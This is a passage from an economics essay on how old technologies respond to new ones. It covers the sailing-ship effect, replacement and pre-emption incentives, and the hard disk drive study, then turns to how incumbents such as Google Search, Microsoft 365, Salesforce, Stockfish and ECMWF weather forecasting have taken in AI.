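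Adner and Kapoor also compared the new generations' market shares over six years, using a regression with 59 observations to estimate the effects of several factors at once. The table gives the estimated effects on the new technology's share, in percentage points, relative to a transition with neither problem.

| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology has much room to improve |
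|---|---|---|
| New technology faces few obstacles | Baseline | −24 |
| New technology faces serious obstacles | −21 | −33 |

The new technology loses 33 points when both problems are present, less than the 45 that their separate effects add up to. One likely reason is that both problems prevent some of the same sales. If a chipmaker cannot use a new machine because no suitable resist exists, that sale is already lost, whether or not the old machine improves.

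As a result, solving only one of the two problems may bring a disappointing gain. By these estimates, removing the obstacles to the new technology raises its share by 21 points if the old one has stopped improving, but by only 9 if it hasn't. Halting the old technology's progress raises the new one's share by 24 points if the obstacles are gone, but by only 12 if they remain.

A slow transition does not always hurt users. Adner and Kapoor point out that chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of components on a chip, despite many delays to new lithography machines. Improvements to the old machines made up for the delays. When an old technology delays its rival by doing the job nearly as well, users lose much less than they would if the old technology had not improved and the rival had still arrived late.

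#### How far to trust the estimates

The study's 59 observations come from only ten transitions, about six for each. A generation that sells badly in its second year will probably sell badly in its third, so the observations contain much less information than 59 unrelated transitions would. The seven-year and eleven-year figures each describe a single generation, so a difficulty specific to I-line or DUV 248 could account for much of the difference.

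Times to dominance also leave out generations that never became dominant. If a new technology failed because the old one kept improving, the delay was effectively permanent, but an average of completed transitions excludes it. The regression handles this better because a failed generation still has a market share, even if it is close to zero.

A more serious weakness is that Adner and Kapoor measured the old technology's room to improve by how much it actually improved. Suppose problems with resists delayed DUV 248. Makers of I-line machines would have kept their customers longer and had more money and time to improve their lenses. The data would then show an old technology with a lot of room to improve, and the regression would attribute the delay to that room even though the resists had caused it. The 24-point estimate could therefore be too high.

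This also limits the study's use for forecasting, because predicting how long a transition will take requires judging beforehand how much the old technology can still improve. The carburettor seemed to have little room left for improvement just before it improved. Henderson's work gives one reason such judgements go wrong, which is that an engineer may understand the machine's limits but overlook changes its suppliers and users can still make.

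The study estimates the effect of improvement in the old technology, whatever caused it. Chipmakers wanted finer circuits every year, so lens and resist makers would have kept improving their products even with no new wavelength in sight. The extra four years for I-line may measure how much an improving incumbent matters, but they don't show how much of the improvement was a response to the threat from a new wavelength.

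### How often does it happen?

De Liso and colleagues observed in 2021 that scholars had applied the sailing-ship effect to many contests between technologies but had mostly taken it for granted. Scholars return to about fifteen cases from two centuries of industrial change. Sick and colleagues list sailing ships, horse-drawn carriages, steam locomotives, alkali manufacture, iron making and the British coal industry. Other writers add gas lighting, ice cut from ponds, hand typesetting, steel bicycle frames, the carburettor and a few cases from electronics and cars.

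Several of these cases are weaker than they first appear. Howells found no effect in alkali manufacture or sail, electricity did not prompt the discovery of the mantle, and sorting explains part of the carburettor's gains. De Liso and colleagues' strict definition, which requires intent, would exclude still more.

Petrol engines may be a better example. Sick and colleagues found patent evidence of a temporary sailing-ship effect as carmakers faced the prospect of electric and fuel-cell vehicles. *The hybrid dilemma* reports that its results often showed both greater effort and spillovers. But limits on carbon emissions pushed carmakers both to develop alternatives and to improve their existing engines, so the limits could have caused a rise in engine patents even if carmakers had not feared electric cars.

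The way researchers choose cases makes the effect look more common than it is. An old technology that vanished within a year or two had no time to improve, and it leaves historians little to write about. The technologies replaced by rotary kilns in cement production and transistors in minicomputers are not famous, and Adner and Kapoor mention both as new technologies that dominated their markets within a matter of quarters.

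This bias can be large. Suppose the old technology improves sharply in 10 of 100 contests, and researchers write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Two thirds of the published cases will then include a sharp improvement, although it happened in only a tenth of all contests.

Other choices lead researchers to underestimate how long an old technology can last. Snow defined a last gasp as an extraordinary gain in efficiency "immediately preceding the death of the technology". This definition excludes old technologies that improved and survived, which are the ones that delayed their rivals most. One example in McGrath's summary is the contest between processors with complex instructions (CISC) and those with simpler ones (RISC). Many people expected RISC to win in the 1990s. Intel's CISC chips adopted a similar idea by breaking each instruction into simpler steps internally. Three decades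 later, their descendants still run a large share of the world's computers, so their improvement doesn't fit Snow's definition.

A fair estimate of how often old technologies improve would start from a complete list of contests between old and new technologies, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Adner and Kapoor come closest, because they followed a whole series of technology generations in one industry, including the failures. Furr and Snow studied every carburettor maker, but in an industry already known for a late burst of improvement. Their work is therefore useful for understanding how firms respond, but of little use for estimating how often old technologies improve.

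The measured delays need adjusting for the same reason. The one year for carburettors and the four extra years for I-line both come from contests in which the old technology improved. If one old technology in four improved enough to add four years and the rest added nothing, the average delay would be one year, but someone who knew only the famous cases would expect four.

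## When an established firm defends the old or adopts the new

Kodak declined to sell Steve Sasson's digital camera because it would have reduced film sales, while the large drug companies eventually took up biotechnology and prospered. What each firm stood to gain may partly explain the difference. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn if it invested minus the profit if it did not. The profit from not investing is easy to misjudge because it depends on whether someone else will introduce the technology.

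### Adopting without a threat

Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from an old product and would earn $120 million if it alone controlled a new technology. If nobody else can introduce the technology, adopting it adds only $20 million a year, because most of the new sales replace old ones. If the change costs the equivalent of $30 million a year, the firm earns more by not adopting it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow analysed this disincentive in 1962, using the example of an invention that lowers production costs. Economists now call it the replacement effect. An outsider has no sales to lose, so its whole profit from the invention is a gain. If costs fall so far that the old method cannot compete, an outsider with a patent gains the full $120 million. If they fall by less, competition from the old method limits the price the outsider can charge. It might then earn only $50 million, but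 that is still more than the established firm's $20 million.

The effect is weaker if the firm can sell both products, perhaps offering the new one to customers who will pay more and the old one to everyone else. *Product Innovation Incentives*, which extends Arrow's analysis from production methods to new products, finds that a monopolist can even have more to gain than an outsider. In its model, this happens if the new product is the better of the two.

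### Adopting to keep a rival out

Now suppose a rival will introduce the technology if the firm does not. The rival would earn $50 million, and the firm's profit would fall from $100 million to $40 million. If the firm adopts the technology, it would earn $120 million. Adopting is now worth $80 million a year, so the firm will pay the $30 million that was too much before.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that an established firm may outbid a newcomer for the patent on a new technology, which economists call pre-emption. In the example, the newcomer would pay up to $50 million a year for the patent and the established firm up to $80 million.

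In general, let M be the firm's profit if it alone controls the new technology, L its profit if the rival enters, and E the rival's profit. The firm will outbid the rival if

M − L > E, or equivalently M > L + E

A single owner must therefore earn more from the market than two competitors would earn together. In this example, M is $120 million and L + E is $90 million. The condition usually holds because competition drives prices down, but it can fail if the rival can do something the firm cannot. For example, if a better design would earn the rival $90 million, L + E would be $130 million and the rival would win. The condition does not depend on the firm's present profit.

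An established firm may win control of a new technology and then not use it. Suppose the firm outbids its rival for the patent at a cost of $50 million a year, and would have to spend another $30 million to convert its factories, an expense the rival would not have. Using the technology would raise the firm's revenue by less than the conversion costs, so it earns most by leaving the patent unused. It then keeps $50 million a year after paying for the patent, compared with $40 million if the rival had won. Users get the technology later than they would have if the rival had won.

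### When pre-emption fails

Even an uncertain threat of entry can make adoption worthwhile. If the rival will enter with probability p, and adopting first would keep it out, adopting is worth $(20 + 60p) million. With a 10% chance of entry, that is $26 million, which is less than the $30 million cost of adopting. With a 25% chance, it is $35 million, which is more than the cost.

Uncertainty about whose research will succeed is more damaging to Gilbert and Newbery's argument, which assumes that the firm that spends the most wins the patent. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum 1982) assumes instead that spending only improves a firm's chances. Suppose the new technology would make the old one worthless, so the winner earns $120 million and the loser nothing. In an auction, both firms would bid up to $120 million. But suppose there is an even chance that the rival's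 research will fail. Success then adds $20 million to the established firm's profit if the rival fails and $120 million if the rival succeeds, an average of $70 million. Success is still worth $120 million to the rival, so the rival invests more.

This result depends on how completely the new technology displaces the old. Gilbert reports that, in plausible examples where the old technology remains a close enough substitute, the established firm invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

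Pre-emption is also expensive when several rivals could enter. If there are two separate routes to the new technology, and a rival on each would pay $50 million, the firm must spend $100 million to protect $80 million. If the firm cannot block every route, adopting may be worth even less than it was without a threat. For example, if a rival will enter whatever the firm does, and the firm would then earn $55 million with the new technology and $40 million without it, adopting adds only $15 million.

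The firm may also be able to buy the technology later. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that pre-emption loses its purpose if firms can sell their patents. If the rival wins, the two firms together earn $90 million, but a single owner would earn $120 million, so a deal would gain them $30 million. If they split that gain equally, winning the patent is worth $65 million to each of them, and whichever can develop the technology more cheaply will win. Competition law may forbid such a deal, which would restore the incentive to pre-empt.

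### Hard disk drives

The theory therefore allows established firms to move either first or last. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimates how strong each motive was among makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, when desktop computers changed from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Over several such changes in disk size, only about half of the established makers ever produced the next size, and those that did started about two years after the newcomers.

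The data come from an annual trade report that recorded each manufacturer, along with prices and quantities. Igami first estimated how readily buyers substituted one size of drive for the other, which determines how many sales of the old drive the new one would displace. Igami then calculated the profit a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, Igami found the adoption costs that best explained when firms entered, left or switched, assuming that firms looked ahead and anticipated their rivals' behaviour.

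Igami then simulated the industry's history with one motive removed. To remove the fear of lost sales, for example, the simulation split each established firm into an old-drive business and an independent venture that could make new drives. A working-paper version, Igami (2013), gives the results in detail. The table shows established firms' lag, calculated as the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drives minus the share of established firms that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

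| Simulation | Lag in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| No concern about displacing old sales | 5.3 |
| No attempt to influence rivals | 16.5 |
| Same adoption cost for both groups | 51.7 |

Established firms' fear of displacing their own sales accounted for about half of their lag in the working paper and at least 57% in the published version. Without the incentive to pre-empt rivals, the lag would have been 59% longer. That incentive roughly offset the fear of displacing sales but did not put established firms ahead.

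Igami estimated the cost of adoption at 1.99 for established firms and 4.60 for newcomers, in the model's units. This is surprising because managers and scholars often blame slow adoption on bureaucracy. But the newcomers' figure includes the cost of setting up a business, much of which they could recover by selling the business. Subtracting the estimated resale value of 4.00 leaves 0.60, so newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself. The last row of the table exaggerates the importance of costs, since that simulation raised the established firms' cost by 66% and lowered the newcomers' at the same time.

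These estimates have no standard errors, so their precision is unknown. Igami also assumed that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would develop. If established firms were more doubtful about small drives than newcomers were, Igami could have mistaken their doubt for a wish to protect old sales.

Established firms also had limited time to pre-empt rivals. In the model, an established firm's chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37% by 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and there was little profit left for another. In another simulation, firms knew in advance that a patent rule would allow only the first adopters to make 3.5-inch drives. Seven of the 11 established firms adopted in 1981, the first year.

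Newcomers were already selling 3.5-inch drives, so the established firms' timing mattered less to customers, as with Kodak's digital cameras. Their delay slowed diffusion only if it made the drives more expensive or scarcer, or made customers who would buy only from a supplier they knew wait.

### Competition near the frontier and far behind it

Firms also differ in how well they can respond to a threat, and fiercer competition can spur leading firms while discouraging those far behind. Suppose two equally advanced firms earn $40 million each, and either would earn $100 million by pulling ahead. If fiercer price competition cuts their current profits to $10 million each but the profit from pulling ahead stays at $100 million, the gain from pulling ahead rises from $60 million to $90 million. For a firm that is far behind and earns nothing, the gain from catching up falls from $40 million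 to $10 million.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues built a model on this contrast and compared it with British firms' US patents. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, tracing an upside-down U. In their model, competition also widens the gap between leaders and followers, leaving more firms in the position where competition discourages innovation. The data supported this prediction, and the curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close.

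Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a successful innovation can itself drive out competitors. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) dealt with this problem by using Thatcher-era policy reforms that changed how easily firms could enter some British industries. It found that when advanced foreign firms set up new operations in Britain, established firms in technologically advanced industries raised their productivity faster and patented more, but those in lagging industries did not. The explanation resembles pre-emption, since only a firm near the frontier can hope to keep an entrant out by innovating.

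The upside-down-U relationship between competition and innovation may not hold everywhere. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) studied hard disk makers from 1996 to 2015, as mergers and exits reduced their number from about a dozen to three. It found that innovation levelled off rather than fell as competition increased, though the pattern varied over time and with firms' productivity. The evidence that too little competition weakens innovation is therefore firmer than the evidence that too much does.

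Both British studies also used patents, which record inventions. A firm that buys a new technology from a supplier may not patent anything, so the results apply less directly to adopting AI than to developing it.

### Why a late adopter can survive

A good product rarely makes a profit unless someone can manufacture, sell and service it and persuade customers that it works. The economist David Teece called the resources needed for this "complementary assets" and argued in the 1980s that their owners often profit more from an invention than the inventor does. The management scholar Mary Tripsas found an example in typesetting, where established machine makers survived changes in technology partly because printers wanted their typefaces, which newcomers could not easily supply.

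An established firm whose sales force already visits a customer can offer the new product at little extra cost. The firm's records of past orders or claims help it adapt the product to that customer's work, and a newcomer may be unable to get those records. Trust matters most when the buyer cannot judge quality in advance. A hospital that is unsure how often a new system makes mistakes may prefer a supplier that has dealt honestly with it for ten years.

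These assets can make a technology worth more to the firm that owns them, a possibility that *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* includes in its definition of a dominant firm. But they also make it safer to wait. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could let the rival enter, copy the technology a year later and use its sales force to recover a profit of $70 million instead of $40 million. Moving first would then be worth $50 million instead of $80 million. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, similarly argues that firms have less reason to improve a product when customers find it hard to switch or are loyal to a brand, because few sales will move to whoever has the better product.

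Complementary assets protect a late adopter only if the new technology still needs them. The drug companies' experience with clinical trials kept its value, but Kodak's skill in making film did not. An established firm can easily misjudge this, because an asset may look secure until customers find another way to buy.

### Which firms should adopt AI early

The replacement effect predicts that firms will be slower to adopt AI where it reduces the sales they earn most from. Two law firms might each earn $3,000 from a ten-hour job, one by charging $300 an hour and the other a fixed fee. If an AI model cuts the work to four hours, the hourly firm's bill falls to $1,200, while the fixed-fee firm still collects $3,000 and saves six hours of labour. Fixed-fee firms should therefore adopt sooner than hourly firms of similar size that do similar work. If they do not, the replacement effect is probably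 weak in law, or clients are already forcing hourly firms to change.

A large company may adopt AI early in its internal work but late in its products. Gilbert finds modest support for the view that better production methods are worth more to large businesses, because the saving applies to more output. An insurer that handles ten million claims a year saves ten times as much from the same tool as one that handles a million, and using the tool need not take sales from its existing products. One could test this by comparing the date each company first used AI internally with the date it first sold an AI product that competes with its main one.

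Established firms should have little reason to adopt AI pre-emptively where any newcomer can rent the same frontier model, since adopting first would not be enough alone to keep rivals out. They should have more reason where early adopters can sign customers to long contracts or collect data that later entrants cannot get. The arrival of an AI start-up should therefore speed up adoption by established firms more in markets with five-year contracts than in those where customers can leave each month. However, long contracts also protect a firm's existing sales, which makes adoption less urgent.

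The British evidence suggests that a firm's starting position matters too. When a capable AI entrant appears, the most productive established firms are likely to invest more, and those far behind are likely to do little or leave the market. To test this, researchers would have to rank firms by their productivity before the entrant arrived, since adopting AI may change the ranking.

Firms with strong complementary assets, such as loyal customers, are likely to adopt AI later than equally threatened firms without them, but also more likely to survive. If late adopters with loyal customers fail as often as other late adopters, AI has probably made those relationships less valuable, and waiting is riskier than the history of drugs or typesetting suggests.

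## Established products and methods that take in AI

A software company that feels threatened by AI usually responds by building an AI model into its product. Its customers then begin to use AI, sometimes without having decided to, so the company's defence spreads the technology. By contrast, a shipowner who responded to steam by ordering a better sailing ship gave customers another reason to stay with sail. Carburettor makers did borrow from fuel injection, but they took only a few parts, whereas a search engine or a word processor can include a complete AI model.

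How much AI features in established products add to diffusion depends on whether one counts access, regular use or changes in work. Users have access once a feature appears in a product they already have. They use it regularly if they rely on it every day or every week. Work has changed when the feature leads people to do different tasks or an employer to need different staff. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access in a single update, but it has much less control over whether they use the feature regularly or whether their work changes.

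### Google Search

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers were treating it as a threat to search. Google opened its own chatbot to the public in March 2023 and began testing AI-written answers in search that May. A year later it began showing these answers, called AI Overviews, above the usual links for everyone in the United States. AI Mode, which replaces the list of links with a conversation, reached American users in May 2025.

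Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews reached two billion people a month. That figure measures access, because the summaries appear whether or not people ask for them. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the pages with a summary and 15% of the pages without one. The gap suggests that many people read the summary and went no further, though some of it probably reflects differences in the kinds of questions they asked.

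AI Mode is better evidence of deliberate use, because people have had to choose it. Google reported 75 million daily users in autumn 2025. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*), so people seem to be asking things they would not have searched for before. Usage may soon be harder to measure. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as merging into one product.

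Most people pay nothing for AI answers in search, so Google has to make money from advertisements. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives search revenue of $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about half the total revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Search revenue rose by 12%, while the number of queries grew at its fastest rate in five years. The 12% rise is consistent with Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), which reports 8% more clicks on advertisements and a 4% higher price per click. Clicks grew by 11% over the first nine months of the year, which implies growth of about 12.5% in the first half.

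Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) reports that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue. This is an example of the replacement effect, since AI Mode is replacing a product that earns more per query, but Google has promoted it anyway. The stock market's reaction is harder to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after the results, which TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of making money from AI search. However, Alphabet's operating income rose by 30%, and its net income fell largely because it had an investment loss of $8.66 billion, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier.

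Google's response did not keep the main entrant out. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and a year later Google's chatbot app, Gemini, had reached a billion users. Smaller entrants had a harder time. Neeva, a search company founded by former Google executives, offered AI-written answers in early 2023, more than a year before Google did so for the general public. It closed its search engine within months, and its founders said persuading people to switch had been harder than building the product.

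Many of the two billion people who see AI Overviews would have tried a chatbot anyway, so Google's contribution to diffusion is smaller than the size of that audience suggests. It is probably largest among people who had no plans to try a chatbot. Starting to use AI this way takes them almost no effort, because they type into the same search box as before.

### Microsoft's office software

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, but it also had established products to defend. A chatbot that drafts documents and analyses spreadsheets competes with Word and Excel for some of the same work. In March 2023 Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for its office programs. It began selling Copilot to large companies that November for $30 per user per month, on top of the existing subscription.

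In January 2026, a little over two years after the full Copilot assistant went on sale, Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for it, about 3% of the more than 450 million paid business seats for its office software. Many more people had access to a simpler chatbot that Microsoft included at no extra charge.

For households, Microsoft instead added Copilot to its American consumer subscriptions in January 2025 and raised their price by $3 a month. Australia's competition regulator sued over a similar change, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Payment for an AI feature is poor evidence of demand if the customer paid only because the alternative was hard to find.

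*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by three Microsoft researchers and a Harvard economist, comes closest to measuring separately whether workers have access to AI, whether they use it, and whether their work changes. In a six-month trial, some of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies were randomly given access to Copilot. In the second half of the trial, about 80% of those with access used it, and the users spent two fewer hours a week on email. The study found no change in the number or mix of tasks that people did. Random selection makes the time saving credible, but a team's work might take longer than six months to change, or might change only if the whole team has the tool.

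Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave staff 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024 and evaluated the results. Users liked Copilot and said it saved them time on written work, but the department found no firm evidence that the time saved had raised its productivity.

OpenAI had no office software of its own to build on, but it reported seven million paid workplace seats for ChatGPT in November 2025, about half of Copilot's total two months later. It also supplies models for Copilot, so it earns revenue from Microsoft's effort to defend its office software. When an incumbent rents the new technology from a challenger in this way, sales of the improved old product help fund the challenger's next version. Makers of carburettors and sailing ships had no such arrangement with their rivals.

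### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for keeping track of customers, and it usually charges companies for each employee who uses it. An AI system that answers customers' questions by itself threatens that business, because a company with fewer support staff needs fewer subscriptions. Salesforce added AI-written text to its products in 2023 and launched Agentforce, which handles customers' requests without a human employee, in October 2024. It first charged $2 per Agentforce conversation, so it could still earn money if the companies using it employed fewer people.

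In December 2025 Salesforce reported more than 9,500 paid Agentforce deals and about $540 million in annualised Agentforce revenue. Even if every deal was with a different customer, they would cover about 6% of the company's roughly 150,000 customers. The revenue was a little over 1% of Salesforce's total. Sierra, a start-up in the same market co-founded by a former Salesforce co-chief executive, announced annualised revenue of $100 million in November 2025, less than two years after its launch.

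Salesforce therefore sold more than five times as much as a leading entrant without shutting it out of the market. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, also said in 2025 that Agentforce had helped the company cut its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce has a strong incentive to publicise that figure because it sells Agentforce, and it moved some of the staff to other jobs.

### Rewriting old software and copying it

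A company can also use AI to improve a product in which customers never see any AI. Programmers have long considered it a mistake to rewrite a working program from scratch, because it takes years and customers gain little from it. Rewrites now take far less time and money. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the cost of the AI at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and says the work took roughly three weeks of one engineer's time. The engineer, Stephen Toub, had a team supporting him and estimates that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

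GitHub used AI to rewrite its Copilot runtime in Rust in about 14.5 weeks, through 128 separate sets of changes with human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). It replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, so users didn't have to wait for the full rewrite. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. However, Toub works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and the estimate that the rewrite would have taken a year or two without AI agents is a guess, since nobody attempted it.

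GitHub's program was a recent AI product, but owners of older software are doing the same. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had six engineers rebuild its shopping app in 12 weeks. Programmers also moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. Willison (2026) reports that this cost an estimated $165,000 and that the new version started 10% faster on Linux, but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

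The Bun case shows that a rewrite may do little to delay a rival. Customers compare what products do for them, and a cleaner program that does the same things barely changes the comparison. The benefit may come later, if engineers can add features to the new code more quickly. Even when customers notice nothing, the rewrite still counts as diffusion because the company's programmers have adopted AI.

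Rewriting software suits AI agents because they can use the old program as a specification and check the new one against it. Outsiders can copy existing products in the same way. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office. The originals ordinarily cost hundreds of dollars a year, and the clones are in a legal grey area. Hobbyists also use AI to reconstruct the source code of video games, which used to take groups of volunteers years.

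The owner still has some advantages over the copier. It has the original source code, its own tests and engineers who know why the program behaves as it does. Engineer's Codex notes that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, such as how it handles an unusual file. A business that exchanges thousands of spreadsheets with its clients may not accept a program that opens only 99% of them correctly. Koebler quotes a researcher who hears from engineers that selling software by subscription is dying, but engineers' fears are weaker evidence than cancelled subscriptions would be.

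Clones built with AI can also hurt an incumbent firm while prolonging the use of the kind of software it sells. A free clone of Office takes sales from Microsoft, but it is still a word processor and a spreadsheet. It makes conventional software cheaper, so people have less reason to move to a system that does the work for them.

### Stockfish and the neural networks

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain. Like most strong chess programs before 2017, it combined a search with an evaluation. The search looked ahead through millions of possible sequences of moves. The evaluation scored each resulting position using rules that people had written and tuned, such as the value of a knight or the danger to an exposed king.

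In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, whose large neural network had learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero judged them so much better that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a match of 1,000. DeepMind did not release the program, but volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in a leading computer championship in 2019.

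Stockfish's developers adopted a small network, of a type that Yu Nasu had designed in 2018 for shogi (Japanese chess), because one as large as AlphaZero's would have slowed the search too much. Its first layer had about 41,000 inputs, each representing a particular piece on a particular square for a given position of the king. At most 30 were active at once, one for each piece other than the kings, and each active input added its own list of 256 numbers to a running total.

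An ordinary move changes only two of these inputs, because a piece leaves one square and arrives on another. The program therefore subtracts one list and adds another, which takes 512 operations, instead of adding up as many as 30 lists, which takes 7,680. It does this twice, once from each player's side. The remaining layers are tiny, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor, whereas Leela needs a graphics card to play at its best.

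The developers added the network in August 2020, making Stockfish roughly 80 to 100 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61% to 64% against the older version. Stockfish then won season after season of the main computer championship. Later versions of its network learned from positions that Leela had evaluated, so the rival's work directly improved Stockfish. In February 2024 the developers released the first version without any handwritten evaluation.

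The network spread quickly because Stockfish was already on phones, laptops and the main chess websites. Chess players cannot use the new Stockfish without its network, so nearly everyone who updated the program used the network regularly, whereas office workers who have Copilot can ignore its button. Stockfish's developers also had no sales to protect, which gave them one less reason to delay.

### Weather forecasting

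A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, advancing a few minutes of simulated time at each step. A learned model trains on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours later, without solving these equations. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next.

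Learned models became a serious threat to physics-based weather forecasting in November 2022, when the Chinese company Huawei presented Pangu-Weather. A year later, Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised machine, while ECMWF used a supercomputer.

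ECMWF, an intergovernmental body, built a machine-learning weather model and began running it alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. ECMWF reported that the new model outperformed the physics-based one by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But the new model used a coarser grid, at about 28 kilometres rather than 9, so each cell covered nearly ten times the area. The energy figure also excludes training and preparing the starting data.

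The United States weather agency, NOAA, put an AI forecasting system based on GraphCast into service in December 2025. One 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the agency's physics-based model needs. NOAA also runs a hybrid that combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones to show the range of likely weather. The agency reports that the combination consistently beats either set alone.

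The learned models still depend on the physics-based method they could replace. Most train on a record of past weather that ECMWF reconstructed by combining observations with its physics-based model. Each forecast also starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that forecasters produce in much the same way. ECMWF had already given entrants such as Huawei and Google much of what they needed by publishing the record of past weather free of charge.

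Physics-based models also do better in some unusual conditions. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading learned models were less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based forecast for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and tended to predict values too close to those in their training data. Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, is designed to combine the strengths of both methods. It calculates large air movements from physical equations and uses a neural network for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation.

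### Stopgaps and lasting hybrids

In all these cases the incumbent took in the new technology within three years, as the table shows.

| Established product or method | Threat | Wide release of a version using AI | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | November 2023 | 11 |
| Google Search | ChatGPT, November 2022 | May 2024 | 17 |
| Salesforce | ChatGPT, November 2022 | October 2024 | 23 |
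| ECMWF forecasts | Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | February 2025 | 27 |
| Stockfish | AlphaZero, December 2017 | August 2020 | 32 |

These incumbents are successful and well known, so the table probably understates how long a typical one takes. They still moved faster than most of the firms Birkinshaw followed. Birkinshaw distinguishes technologies that change how a firm makes its product, which typically develop over decades, from those that change how customers use it, which develop over years. In software, AI changes both, and a company can deliver the result as an update.

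Research on carburettors gives some idea of whether such hybrids last. INSEAD Knowledge reports that makers who only refined the carburettor ended up selling to a much smaller group of customers. Those who combined it with fuel injection were more likely to survive and to switch to fuel injection, although their ordinary carburettors improved more slowly. Furr and Snow call such hybrids possible "stepping-stones". In their study, the hybrid was temporary, but firms learned useful things from making it.

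In *The Prius Approach*, Furr and Snow call a hybrid product a "blocking hybrid" when a company introduces it to hold back a rival. Their examples include hard disk makers' response to solid-state drives. Google and Microsoft may well have wanted both to learn and to block rivals, and a customer's experience would be the same whatever the motive.

Other hybrids last, such as the Intel processors that borrowed from the rival RISC design. Intel took 11 years to bring them out, according to a separate INSEAD Knowledge article. A hybrid seems likely to last when its old part still does something the new technology cannot do as well or as cheaply. Stockfish dropped its handwritten evaluation within four years because the network did the same job better. It kept the search because the search does a different job, checking the network's judgements by looking many moves ahead.

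A standard result in statistics can be used to test whether a physics-based weather forecast is worth combining with a more accurate learned one. Suppose the physics-based forecast has errors 20% larger than the learned one. A weighted average of the two still beats the learned forecast alone, as long as the correlation between their errors is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The physics-based forecast is therefore worth keeping as long as its errors are different enough and the gain in accuracy justifies the cost of the supercomputer. Researchers have begun to build systems that forecast directly from observations, which could remove the need for physics-based starting data.

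By the same reasoning, AI inside office software should last as long as people need to read, check and edit what it produces. Menus and toolbars would lose most of their value if AI agents prepared a company's accounts and sent them directly to another company's agents. Google's list of links is probably less likely to last, since many people already read only the summary.

### When a weaker feature is good enough

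Hybrids may also spread a shallow form of AI and delay a deeper one. *The Hybrid Trap* (Suarez, Utterback and colleagues, 2018) argues that mature companies often lack the resolve to commit to a new technology, so they produce watered-down versions even when customers are ready for the full one. The paper sees this mainly as a danger to the company, because it leaves an opening for new competitors. But if the hybrid is bundled with something customers already buy, the competitors may suffer instead.

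Suppose an hour of a worker's time costs the employer $40. A separate AI tool costs $30 a month and saves five hours a month, for a net gain of $170, so four hours of training, which cost $160, pay for themselves in less than a month. Now suppose the worker's office software already includes a feature that saves four hours a month. The separate tool then saves only one more hour, worth $40, so its net gain falls to $10 a month and the training takes 16 months to pay off. Most employers would not buy the separate tool, even though it saves more time.

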